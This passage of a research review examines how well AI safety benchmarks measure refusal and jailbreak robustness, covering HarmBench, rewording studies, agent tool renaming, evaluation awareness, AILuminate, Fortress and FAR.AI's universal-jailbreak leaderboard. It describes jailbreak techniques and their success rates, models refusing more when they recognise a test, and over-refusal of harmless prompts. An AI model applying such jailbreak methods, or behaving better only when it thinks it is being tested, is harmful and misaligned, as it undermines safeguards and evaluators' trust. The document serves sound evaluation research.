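Combining different abilities in one score can produce this pattern. Suppose a test has equal numbers of direct requests and copyright requests. One developer's model refuses 90% of the direct requests and 70% of the copyright requests, while another's refuses 70% and 90%. Both models score 80%, so the analysis treats them as equally able, and every item then seems to favour one developer. Scoring the two types separately removes the apparent unfairness, because the analysis then compares each model with others that are equally good at that type.

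The fall from 13 items to one makes the improvement look more complete than it is. The audit also reports a looser cutoff, which each item has a 5% chance of exceeding if the developer makes no difference, so about 20 of the 398 items should exceed it by chance. With a single score 94 items exceeded it, and with separate scores 50 did. Some of that excess may arise because models from one developer resemble one another, which the simulations don't include.

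Scoring each type of request separately can also hide a real difference between developers. If a developer trains its models especially hard on copyright, their copyright scores rise, and the analysis then compares them only with models that also do well on copyright. The fact that the flags disappear suggests that the two developers' models differ mainly in how they handle whole types of request rather than a few odd items, but it doesn't show that the developers train their models alike.

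The audit flagged no items at the strict cutoff when it compared closed models with open ones, although the average pass rate was 0.776 for closed models and 0.507 for open models. The closed models refused much more often, but closed and open models with the same estimated ability behaved similarly on each item.

### Weak points of the audit

The two language models that judged the answers could have created some of the structure. For example, a judge may be unable to distinguish a real excerpt of a novel from an invented one, so its mistakes on copyright items would differ from its mistakes on other items. One judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so a bias toward familiar wording could also have produced apparent differences between OpenAI and Anthropic.

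HELM's judges use a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top grade. An answer that one judge marked slightly lower therefore counted as a failure, the same as full compliance. If contextual requests draw more partly cautious answers than direct ones do, this rule alone could make the two look more different. The audit reports results only for this threshold, though a looser one would be easy to try.

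Nor did the audit repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own scoring, so its conclusions apply to HELM's version of the benchmark.

Some of the 81 AI models are closely related, which is a subtler problem. They include Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with and without its reasoning hidden. When the test hides one version's answer, the other version's answer to the same prompt may still be in the training data. Extra dimensions can then improve predictions by capturing similarities between related models. A stricter test would hide whole models, and ideally all models from the same developer.

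These problems make the exact sizes of the gains doubtful. They cast less doubt on the finding that copyright differs from the rest, because the gap was large and has a reasonable explanation.

### Eight benchmarks, three factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for separate dimensions in a wider set of tests, with newer AI models and different judges. They collected responses from 192 AI models on eight benchmarks and fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every AI model an ability estimate for each benchmark. Then, for the 134 AI models with complete results, they used *factor analysis* to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities.

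One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The first factor is the easiest to interpret. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues found a weaker form of this trade-off. Averaging the three scores would partly hide the trade-off.

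The other two factors are harder to interpret, since each rests on only two benchmarks. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight that use simple text matching to judge answers, so their shared factor could reflect the scoring method instead of a kind of harm. The name "contextual harm" also fits AdvBench poorly, because its prompts are short, direct requests. Do-Not-Answer tests how models handle harmful requests, so it is odd that it shares a factor with TruthfulQA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise the statistical pattern and are not necessarily validated constructs.

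They describe only the finding of "at least two" factors as robust, because some of their criteria support three and others two. As a check, they analysed all the items together and tested the predictions on AI models left out of the fit, which avoids part of the problem with the HELM audit. A second dimension improved the predictions by about 5%, a third by another 2.5% and a fourth by less than 1%.

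The HELM audit looks for several dimensions within HarmBench, while the main analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treats HarmBench as measuring a single ability and examines how that ability relates to other benchmarks. The results are still compatible. The version of HarmBench in their analysis had 296 items, 196 of them direct requests, so it apparently left out the copyright requests, which fit worst with the other items in the HELM data.

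Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also measured how unstable these fits can be. They split their AI models into two random halves, found the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half and refitted the items in the other. The 25 items kept 38% of their discrimination. With added assumptions that discourage extreme values, they kept 76%. Anyone who uses such a fit to choose the "best" prompts for a safety test should repeat this check.

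### When the difference matters

One HarmBench score may be good enough for ranking a broad range of AI models. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional two-parameter logistic (2PL) model to nearly the same HELM data, with the same strict pass rule. It ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks they studied. This doesn't show that HarmBench has only one dimension, because the model's ability estimate is close to a weighted count of passes and would match the raw score even if HarmBench had several. Seventeen randomly chosen HarmBench items ranked unseen models much as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.92, which is better evidence that the total is stable.

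But someone who cares about one type of request can be misled. If abilities follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen models will rank in opposite orders on two abilities with probability arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the abilities. That is about 21% of pairs for direct and contextual requests (r = 0.785) and about 35% for direct requests and copyright (r = 0.451).

The choice of items matters most when two models have nearly equal scores. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five capability benchmarks and five families of open models, such as Llama and Qwen. They rescored the models on the half of the items where equally able models from different families performed most alike. They chose these items using models from one set of uploaders and scored models from another. The overall rankings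 hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, the order reversed for 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other. Random selections with the same number of items and the same mix of subjects and difficulty reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs.

Zheng and Yang tested knowledge and reasoning, so their percentages may not apply to safety. But safety scores can be almost as close. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the HELM audit had average pass rates of 0.866 and 0.889, a gap of 2.3 points. A different share of copyright items could easily change which developer scores higher.

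The correlations within HarmBench also help interpret its correlation with a private corpus. Suppose the corpus measured one of the three abilities perfectly, and pass rates for the three types of request varied equally across AI models. Given the audit's correlations and item counts, the corpus would correlate with the total HarmBench score at about 0.93 if it measured refusal of direct requests, 0.91 for contextual requests and 0.72 for copyright. So if a developer found a correlation of 0.3 between HarmBench and a private corpus of ordinary harmful requests, HarmBench's mixture of abilities could explain only a small part of the disagreement. The rest would have to come from something else, such as noise, the judge or how the attackers phrased their requests.

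## What changes when the prompts change

A benchmark and a private corpus may produce different scores simply because they contain different prompts. Researchers can study this by rewording public prompts, or replacing them with prompts from real users, and measuring how much the scores change.

### Benchmark prompts and ordinary use

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity by the words that prompts share and by a neural network's numerical representation of each prompt. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 with the first method and 0.19 with the second, but their average similarity to user queries was only about 0.06.

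The benchmarks therefore cover a narrow range of requests that looks little like ordinary use. Part of the gap may reflect how varied ordinary use is, since two random user queries probably have little in common either. Still, a tester cannot use a clean benchmark result to set an upper limit on how often a model fails in ordinary use without assuming that the two kinds of prompts cause failures at related rates. Kaur also used two measures that compare whole collections of prompts, and on these AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

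None of this shows how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, and a benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use but closely match what attackers write, as its makers intend. Kaur says that checking this would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and she knows of no public one. A private red-team corpus might not be enough either, because paid testers may write differently from criminals.

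### Near-copies and alarming words

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for faults in the benchmark prompts themselves. Both work for Labelbox, a data vendor that may have a commercial interest in the quality of other people's datasets. They found that only 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts were distinct at the similarity threshold they chose. If each group of near-copies counts as one prompt, a test on AdvBench with no flagged responses gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.4% on the rate of flagged responses, instead of the 0.57% from all 520.

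They also found many alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", which they think real attackers would avoid. To test the effect of these phrases, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the prompts without them while keeping the harmful purpose. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench and from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT.

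Rewriting the prompts also changed how the models ranked. On HarmBench, the Spearman correlation between the ten models' published rates before and after rewriting is about −0.1. GPT-4o tied for the lowest rate on the original prompts (0.5%) and had the highest on the rewritten ones (89%). The correlation is about 0.2 on AdvBench and 0.4 on StrongREJECT, although most models' original rates there were so close to zero that their order means little. With only ten models, unrelated rankings could easily produce any of these correlations. Even so, a private corpus could start from the same list of harmful requests as a public benchmark and rank models quite differently.

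Golchin and Wetter's experiment can't establish their conclusion that alarming words cause most refusals, because the rewriting also changed the setting of each request. The new version may have been harder to recognise as harmful, or it may have been less harmful. They tried to rule out the second possibility by counting an attack as successful only if the answer served the original purpose and would be practical in the real world, but that check relied on the same model that wrote the new versions. The result is much better evidence that a low score on the original prompts doesn't carry over to these rewrites than it is of why it doesn't.

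### One request in five versions

Milder rewording has a much smaller effect. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and prepared four more versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. They gave the same texts to five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no model in the test, judged the responses and agreed closely with a human annotator on a sample of 185 in both languages.

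No version was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared new versions with the original in 20 tests. Six differences were statistically significant, and five of those were lower rates of harmful compliance with the new version. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% with the Chinese translation.

The table gives the share of requests that received harmful help. The middle column is the simple average of the five published rates.

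| Model | Original wording | Average of five versions | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

Zhou and colleagues say that the original wording underestimates how vulnerable the models are. That is true for an attacker who tries all five versions, but extra tries can only raise the harm rate. For someone who sends one version chosen at random, the original wording overestimates the harm rate of three of the five models. The ranking also depends on which rate is used. Gemini 2.5 Pro is third safest by the original wording and by the average across versions, but the least safe if one success in five tries is enough to count.

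The extra successes were not just luck. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models at their least random setting, and no additional request succeeded. Changes in meaning also explain little of the effect. The judge rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as keeping the original intent, compared with 82% of the indirect questions. Excluding the versions that failed this check lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's final figure only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

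However, three of the four new versions came from the same machine-translation system, so the five versions are not a representative sample of how people might phrase a request. The new versions also mostly left the requests as blunt as before, which may be why the effects were much smaller than in *Intent Laundering*. No fixed set of prompts can measure how well a model resists an attacker who changes approach after each refusal.

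Rewording also affects whether models refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues made the same changes to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public test of over-refusal. For 6% to 18% of these prompts, depending on the model, the model answered the original wording but refused at least one reworded version. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) also found that models can answer one paraphrase of a harmless prompt and refuse another, an inconsistency that a model's overall refusal rate can hide.

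Some benchmarks are less sensitive to rewording. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests how models weigh safety against operational goals, reports that paraphrasing the goals changed one model's harm score by five points and three other models' scores by less than 0.2. The test did not reword the rest of the scenario.

### Fewer refusals without more harm

A drop in refusals after rewording doesn't necessarily mean the model is giving more harmful help. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmful prompts from OR-Bench and replaced words that make refusal more likely. Across five sizes of Qwen3.5, refusals fell by 8 to 20 percentage points, but the share of responses that a separate model judged harmful rose by at most 2.6 points. The models may have answered safely, the replacements may have made the requests milder, or the judge may have missed some harm because the alarming words were gone.

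Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern in the study by Zhou and colleagues. With the Chinese translation, it refused less often (59% instead of 71%) but gave harmful help less often too (8% instead of 15%). The cap of 256 tokens on each answer may have cut some answers off before they became useful. Still, on the same responses, a benchmark that counts refusals would show the model to be less safe with the Chinese translation, while one that counts harmful answers would show it to be safer.

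*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers one explanation for refusals that don't depend on harm. During safety training, a model can learn to refuse harmless phrases because they often appeared in harmful training requests. Refusals fell as the researchers reworded these phrases to be less like the training requests. A private corpus written in a different style might contain fewer of the phrases, and models could refuse its prompts less often for that reason alone.

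The judge's instructions are also a prompt, and rewording them can change the score even when the test stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the instructions. An experiment that rewords the test prompts therefore has to keep the judge and its instructions fixed, and check the judge's accuracy on both the old and the new prompts.

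### Names of tools

Changing the wording without changing the harm is easier in tests of agents, because the tester can count what the agent does instead of judging what it writes. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools in three public benchmarks, left the harmful action and the scoring rule unchanged, and ran agents 28,904 times.

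In Agent Security Bench, most of the attacker's tools have alarming names such as "DNSPoisoning". Giving them neutral names raised the attack success rate from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5 mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In MCPTox, most of the tool names are neutral. Replacing them with alarming ones lowered the attack success rate from 32.0% to 21.0% for GPT-5 mini and from 9.0% to 4.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

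Alarming words may not fully explain these results, because the new names in MCPTox were also longer than the old ones and had more parts. When Karamchandani and colleagues tested harmless names of the same length and form as a control, GPT-5 mini's rate fell by 8.5 points, compared with 11 points for the alarming names. The same harmless names made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, so the explanation may differ between models. *Intent Laundering* describes no comparable control, such as rewrites that change the setting but keep the alarming words.

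In AgentDojo, the third benchmark, attacks misuse ordinary tools. Giving one of these tools an alarming name changed the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini by only half a point, but the model's success on legitimate tasks that needed the tool fell by 5.4 points.

The answer format can also affect the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scoring 90% on a multiple-choice bias benchmark can score 99% on the same questions without the answer options. As with the two versions of SG-Bench, the new format changes the task, so the gap doesn't show that either score is wrong.

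### Recognising a test

If a model recognises a test and refuses more often than it would in real use, its score will overstate its safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises several studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more and got higher safety scores. It warns that recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are different things. The prompts themselves could also explain the association, since a crude request for something very harmful both looks like a test and deserves a refusal.

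*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect. It compared a model's responses when its reasoning included a sentence about being tested with its responses when the researchers cut that sentence and let the model continue. A sentence about a safety test raised the refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points. A sentence about a capabilities test raised it by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The comparison used only continuations with no further mention of a test, and these may differ between the two conditions in other ways.

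Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran 200 HarmBench prompts on 35 open models with different framings. The average compliance rate fell from 18.0% with the original prompts to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models behaved well only during tests, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes them more careful. But most of the difference disappeared when a keyword rule replaced the language-model judge.

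Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) also tried to make test prompts look more like real use. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, they had a model rewrite 371 role-playing scenarios in a more natural style, then tested six other models on both versions. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points and refusals rose by 13, so the models behaved better on the more realistic prompts.

The published example shows that the rewriting changed the task. In the original, the model has to continue a conversation as an employee who is spreading rumours about a colleague. In the new version, a user asks for advice on how to damage the colleague's reputation. A model could reasonably play the character and refuse to give the advice, whether or not it suspects a test. The rewriting also made the prompts only somewhat more realistic. By the researchers' own measure, the share that resembled real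 use rose from 15% to 26%.

Measures of whether a model recognizes a test can be misleading. Some studies train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from real ones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that a standard probe labelled 94.5% of real-use prompts as tests after researchers put them into a benchmark format. Training the probe on examples that separated format from purpose reduced this error to 7.2%. Neither probe flagged prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench as tests, so there is little reason yet to think recognition explains models' scores on those benchmarks.

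A model might recognize a test even if the format is perfectly realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes recognition caused by the test environment from recognition caused by the task itself. A tester can fix an unrealistic environment, but a model may still suspect it is being tested if nobody would yet give the task to an AI. Private red-teaming of extreme risks would have the same problem.

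### Prompts from real conversations

Developers can avoid artificial prompts by using real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removes identifying information and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next response, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the model's real conversations to check the predictions. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

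Williams and colleagues first checked whether these prompts look like tests by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The traditional evaluations covered mathematics, coding, scheming and cheating on tasks, but did not include a set of harmful chat requests like HarmBench. The result also shows only that a model can recognise these evaluations when asked, not that it acts differently in them.

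They then compared the random sample with "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that OpenAI keeps because they led earlier models to misbehave. Both sets come from real users, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of selection. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between two releases, the random sample correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time and the selected prompts 54%, which is close to chance. These percentages are rough because the comparison covers at most nine kinds of banned content in each of three releases. But it is some of the most direct evidence that a private collection of past failures can poorly predict how often a model will fail in use.

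The random sample did less well at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the selected prompts in six of nine categories, but overall it did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

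That error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, such as the way tools behave, rather than from different prompts. Williams and colleagues separated the effect of these differences from the effect of using the previous model's conversations. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. So a test with perfectly realistic prompts can still give the wrong answer if the rest of the system is different.

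Outside researchers usually can't get a developer's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. OpenAI did all this work on its own models with its own graders, so the results may not carry over to other developers.

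Random samples of ordinary conversations also tend to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Attack prompts are better suited to finding them.

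## Public scores beside the results of private testing

Ideally, a public score and a private test result would differ only in whether the developer could have seen the prompts. In practice, the prompts' difficulty and topics, the judge, the attacker's effort and the model version usually differ too. No published study yet appears to have correlated results on a private corpus with public benchmark scores for the same models. But some published tests hold enough of these factors constant to rule out a few explanations for a gap between public and private results.

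### Two halves of one test

MLCommons, a non-profit group run by companies and academics, built a safety benchmark of 24,000 English prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). MLCommons randomly split the prompts into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Developers can request the whole practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. The group keeps the official set secret and holds other prompts in reserve, so it can rotate them in and look for signs of overfitting.

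The prompts were split at random, so the two halves should be about equally hard and similar in topic coverage. If the same judge grades the same model version on both, a gap larger than chance would explain probably comes from training or tuning on the practice prompts. The test is big enough to detect a small gap. If a model gives bad answers to 1% of practice prompts and exposure to those prompts makes no difference, its rate on the official prompts should usually fall between about 0.75% and 1.25%. A rate of 1.5% on the official prompts would be a strong sign that the model had learned something specific to the practice set. The real margin is somewhat wider because the companies that supplied the prompts could write some of them as variants of one another.

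Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's mistakes the largest source of error they have seen in AILuminate's scores. Those mistakes matter less for comparing the two halves, since they should affect both alike.

If the halves agree, however, that is evidence of reliability (the benchmark gives consistent results) and not of construct validity (it measures the property it is meant to measure). Both halves of AILuminate consist of single prompts, written to the same instructions and graded under the same rules. Neither contains attacks by an expert who adapts to the model's replies, and Ghosh and colleagues say that such an attacker would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. So the comparison can detect training on published prompts, but it can't show whether the benchmark measures the same property as a red-team exercise.

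Ghosh and colleagues give no scores for either half, and MLCommons does not appear to have published practice and official scores side by side. A developer could try the comparison with the free demo, but the demo uses Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, as its judge, while the official test uses a secret combination of several models. A gap between the two scores could therefore come from the difference in judges alone.

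It is also unclear whether the official prompts have all stayed hidden. Ghosh and colleagues say the public sample comes from the practice set, while MLCommons' *Technical Users* page says it comes from the official one. If the page is right, about 1,200 official prompts are public, but the effect on scores would be limited. A model that had learned to handle all of those prompts and failed on 2% of the rest would fail on 1.8% of the full set instead of 2%.

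The other obvious candidate is *Fortress*, a benchmark of about 1,010 expert-written attack prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime. Scale AI, the data company that made it, has published 500 of the prompts and kept the rest private. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain, and three language models vote on each question. The tested model's risk score is the share of questions that get a "yes", averaged across prompts. Each harmful prompt also has a harmless counterpart, used to measure over-refusal.

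Scale AI's leaderboard uses both public and private prompts but reports one risk score for each model. A model that scored 5% on the public half and 25% on the private half would get about the same overall score as a model that scored 15% on both. Scale could easily show any such gap by publishing the two scores separately. If each had a margin of error of three points, a gap of more than about four points would be hard to attribute to chance. However, Scale doesn't explain how it chose the public prompts, so a gap might also mean that it had published the easier ones.

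Small changes to the model can produce gaps of this size too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 24.4% on the leaderboard without extended thinking and 18.1% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.9% for the March version to 61.7% for the June version. A difference of six or seven points between a public score and a private result would therefore mean little unless both came from the same version of the model with the same settings.

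### Training on published prompts

Tuning a model on practice prompts may make it safer only on those prompts or safer in general. MLCommons expects developers to tune on the practice test, but it threatens to exclude those who use methods that raise scores without making their systems safer. If tuning lowers the rate of bad answers equally on the practice half and the hidden half, the improvement extends to new prompts of the same kind, though it may not extend to long conversations or determined attackers.

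Exposure to published test prompts could also make a model's score worse. One post, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, examines a scenario published in 2024 that tempts a model into insider trading. It argues that publishing such prompts may increase violations and make scores less reliable. A related post, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, reports that Claude Haiku 3 broke the rule against insider trading more often on the published prompt, and on variants of about the same length, than on much shorter or longer ones. This is weak evidence about training, because length alone could produce the pattern even if the model was never trained on the prompt. Still, it is a reason not to assume that contamination always improves a public score.

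### A private test without a target model

Many private corpora contain attacks that testers kept because they worked, but a private test can avoid this kind of selection. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts for Scale AI's retired *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, 91.5% of them without targeting a particular model. They practised by sending 212 other prompts to three models that were not on the leaderboard, and left those prompts out of the test. A colleague who had not seen any model's responses then chose the final prompts.

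This protects the ranking from the bias of judging one model with attacks saved from tests of another. Scale AI acknowledges that it can't remove every advantage. The red-teamers had trained mostly on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They may have known those models' weaknesses best, but the developers may also have trained the models on the team's earlier attacks.

Scale ranked models only by responses that it considered harmful by almost any standard, such as hate speech. It counted conspiracy theories and sexual content as "low harm" and left them out of the ranking. It said that the right definition of harm depends on the product, since a companion app may allow sexual role-play that a general assistant should refuse. A developer's corpus normally follows the developer's own policy, so it could rank models differently from Scale's test even if the prompts in both were equally difficult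 and secret.

Scale retired the leaderboard in January 2025. Prompts are easier to keep secret from the public than from developers. When a tester runs a private test through a company's online service, the company receives the prompts and could store them.

### What developers have published

Developers can run public and private tests on the same model, but the results they publish seldom allow a clear comparison. OpenAI, for example, moved from standard sets of forbidden requests, on which its models scored almost perfectly, to harder sets drawn from real conversations. OpenAI built both kinds itself, so a lower score on the newer set reflects harder prompts rather than secrecy.

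In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the findings. This removed a common obstacle, because developers usually run their private tests only on their own models. But the companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the exercise, so the results don't exactly describe the systems customers were using. The exercise also covered only a few models from each company, far too few to establish a correlation between private test results and public benchmark scores.

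### The same requests with and without an attack

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, is the most useful comparison. The group tested four leading models with plain harmful requests, then with jailbreaks wrapped around requests from the same list. The 360 requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were requests for technical information that is itself harmful, and half openly stated a harmful purpose.

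For the jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, fake documents with gaps to fill, false claims of authority and encoded text. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They first tested each attack on eight requests in each area and kept it in that area if it succeeded on at least half. They then tested it on 24 new requests and, if it again succeeded on at least half, on all 72 in the area. They called an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

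| Model | Plain requests answered (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |

Timm and colleagues made each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any response was harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one request, but Gemini had 249 universal jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. None of the four models gave any harmful help on the 180 requests that openly stated a harmful purpose, so all four would have scored as equally safe on a benchmark made of such requests.

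The same model did much worse under attack on the same requests, so neither the requests' topics nor earlier exposure to them can explain the gap. The larger number of attempts isn't a good explanation either, because a universal jailbreak has to work on at least 54 of 72 requests, and a model that rarely complies would almost never comply with that many by chance.

The judge is also unlikely to have caused the gap. Timm and colleagues scored both parts with the same three automated checks, which they compared with human labels on 600 responses to jailbreaks. The checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. At those rates, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and would usually miss the 75% cutoff. The counts for Gemini and Grok are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although the error rates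 may vary between attacks.

Missed harmful answers are a more serious concern for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The human check provides little evidence of how often the judge misses harmful answers from these two models, because it covered earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, on which attacks rarely succeeded. But a jailbreak that worked on every request would have gone undetected only if the judge had missed more than half of the harmful answers in the first round. The judge could have missed that many for a few attacks, but probably not for hundreds.

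Neither part of the comparison is a standard public benchmark, and many of the jailbreak techniques came from public papers and forums. Timm and colleagues adapted these techniques because they expected developers to have patched the exact published versions. So the results show that how well a model refuses plain requests can differ from how well it resists jailbreaks. They don't show that public and private tests must disagree, because a public benchmark that included jailbreaks might have found the same difference between models.

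There is some indirect evidence that public scores agree with private test results. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports results from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, with 31 jailbreak methods. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80, where higher is safer. Those are the same two families in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. But the results agree by family, not for identical models, and two models from one developer can differ greatly. On FORTRESS, OpenAI's o3 had a risk score of 16.0%, while GPT-4.1 had 53.0%.

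The other limit is the small number of models. The Spearman correlation between plain requests answered and total universal jailbreaks is high, at about 0.83, but it would have been 0.5 if Gemini had refused the one plain request it answered, and 1 if GPT-5.6 Sol had refused its one request instead. The correlation is too sensitive to a single answer to show whether the two tests rank models alike.

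### What the jailbreak counts mean

The leaderboard totals that news coverage focused on, 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depend on how many attacks of each kind the testers chose to run. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert ones. For Gemini the shares were about 2% and 46%. At the same rates, 500 random attacks and 1,000 expert ones on each model would have produced totals of about 800 for Grok and 470 for Gemini.

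The two models ranked in the same order under random and expert attacks, although the expert attacks succeeded more often. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not find new ones. That is plausible, but both sets of attacks combined the same 67 techniques and used the same requests and judge. A red-teamer who was free to invent other techniques might have found different weaknesses.

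Timm and colleagues also estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and runs a cheap test on each candidate before a thorough one. Without the cheap test, the median cost across the five areas rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Grok remains cheaper to break under every set of assumptions they tried.

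Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of about $14,200 on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found none for either model, so the bound doesn't show which is harder to break. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the 95% upper bound on the share that would work is about 0.3%. There are more than 100 million possible combinations of their techniques by their count, so some 300,000 could still work. The cost bound also applies only to someone who searches in the same way, and an attacker with a better method than random search might find a jailbreak for much less.

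The tests covered each company's whole online service, including its filters. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request before the model could answer, so Claude's perfect score on those requests reflects its filter. Gemini's service blocked nearly all the biological requests but almost none of the others.

New versions can also improve in one area and get worse in another. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A developer that reported only the biology results would have described the update as a clear improvement.

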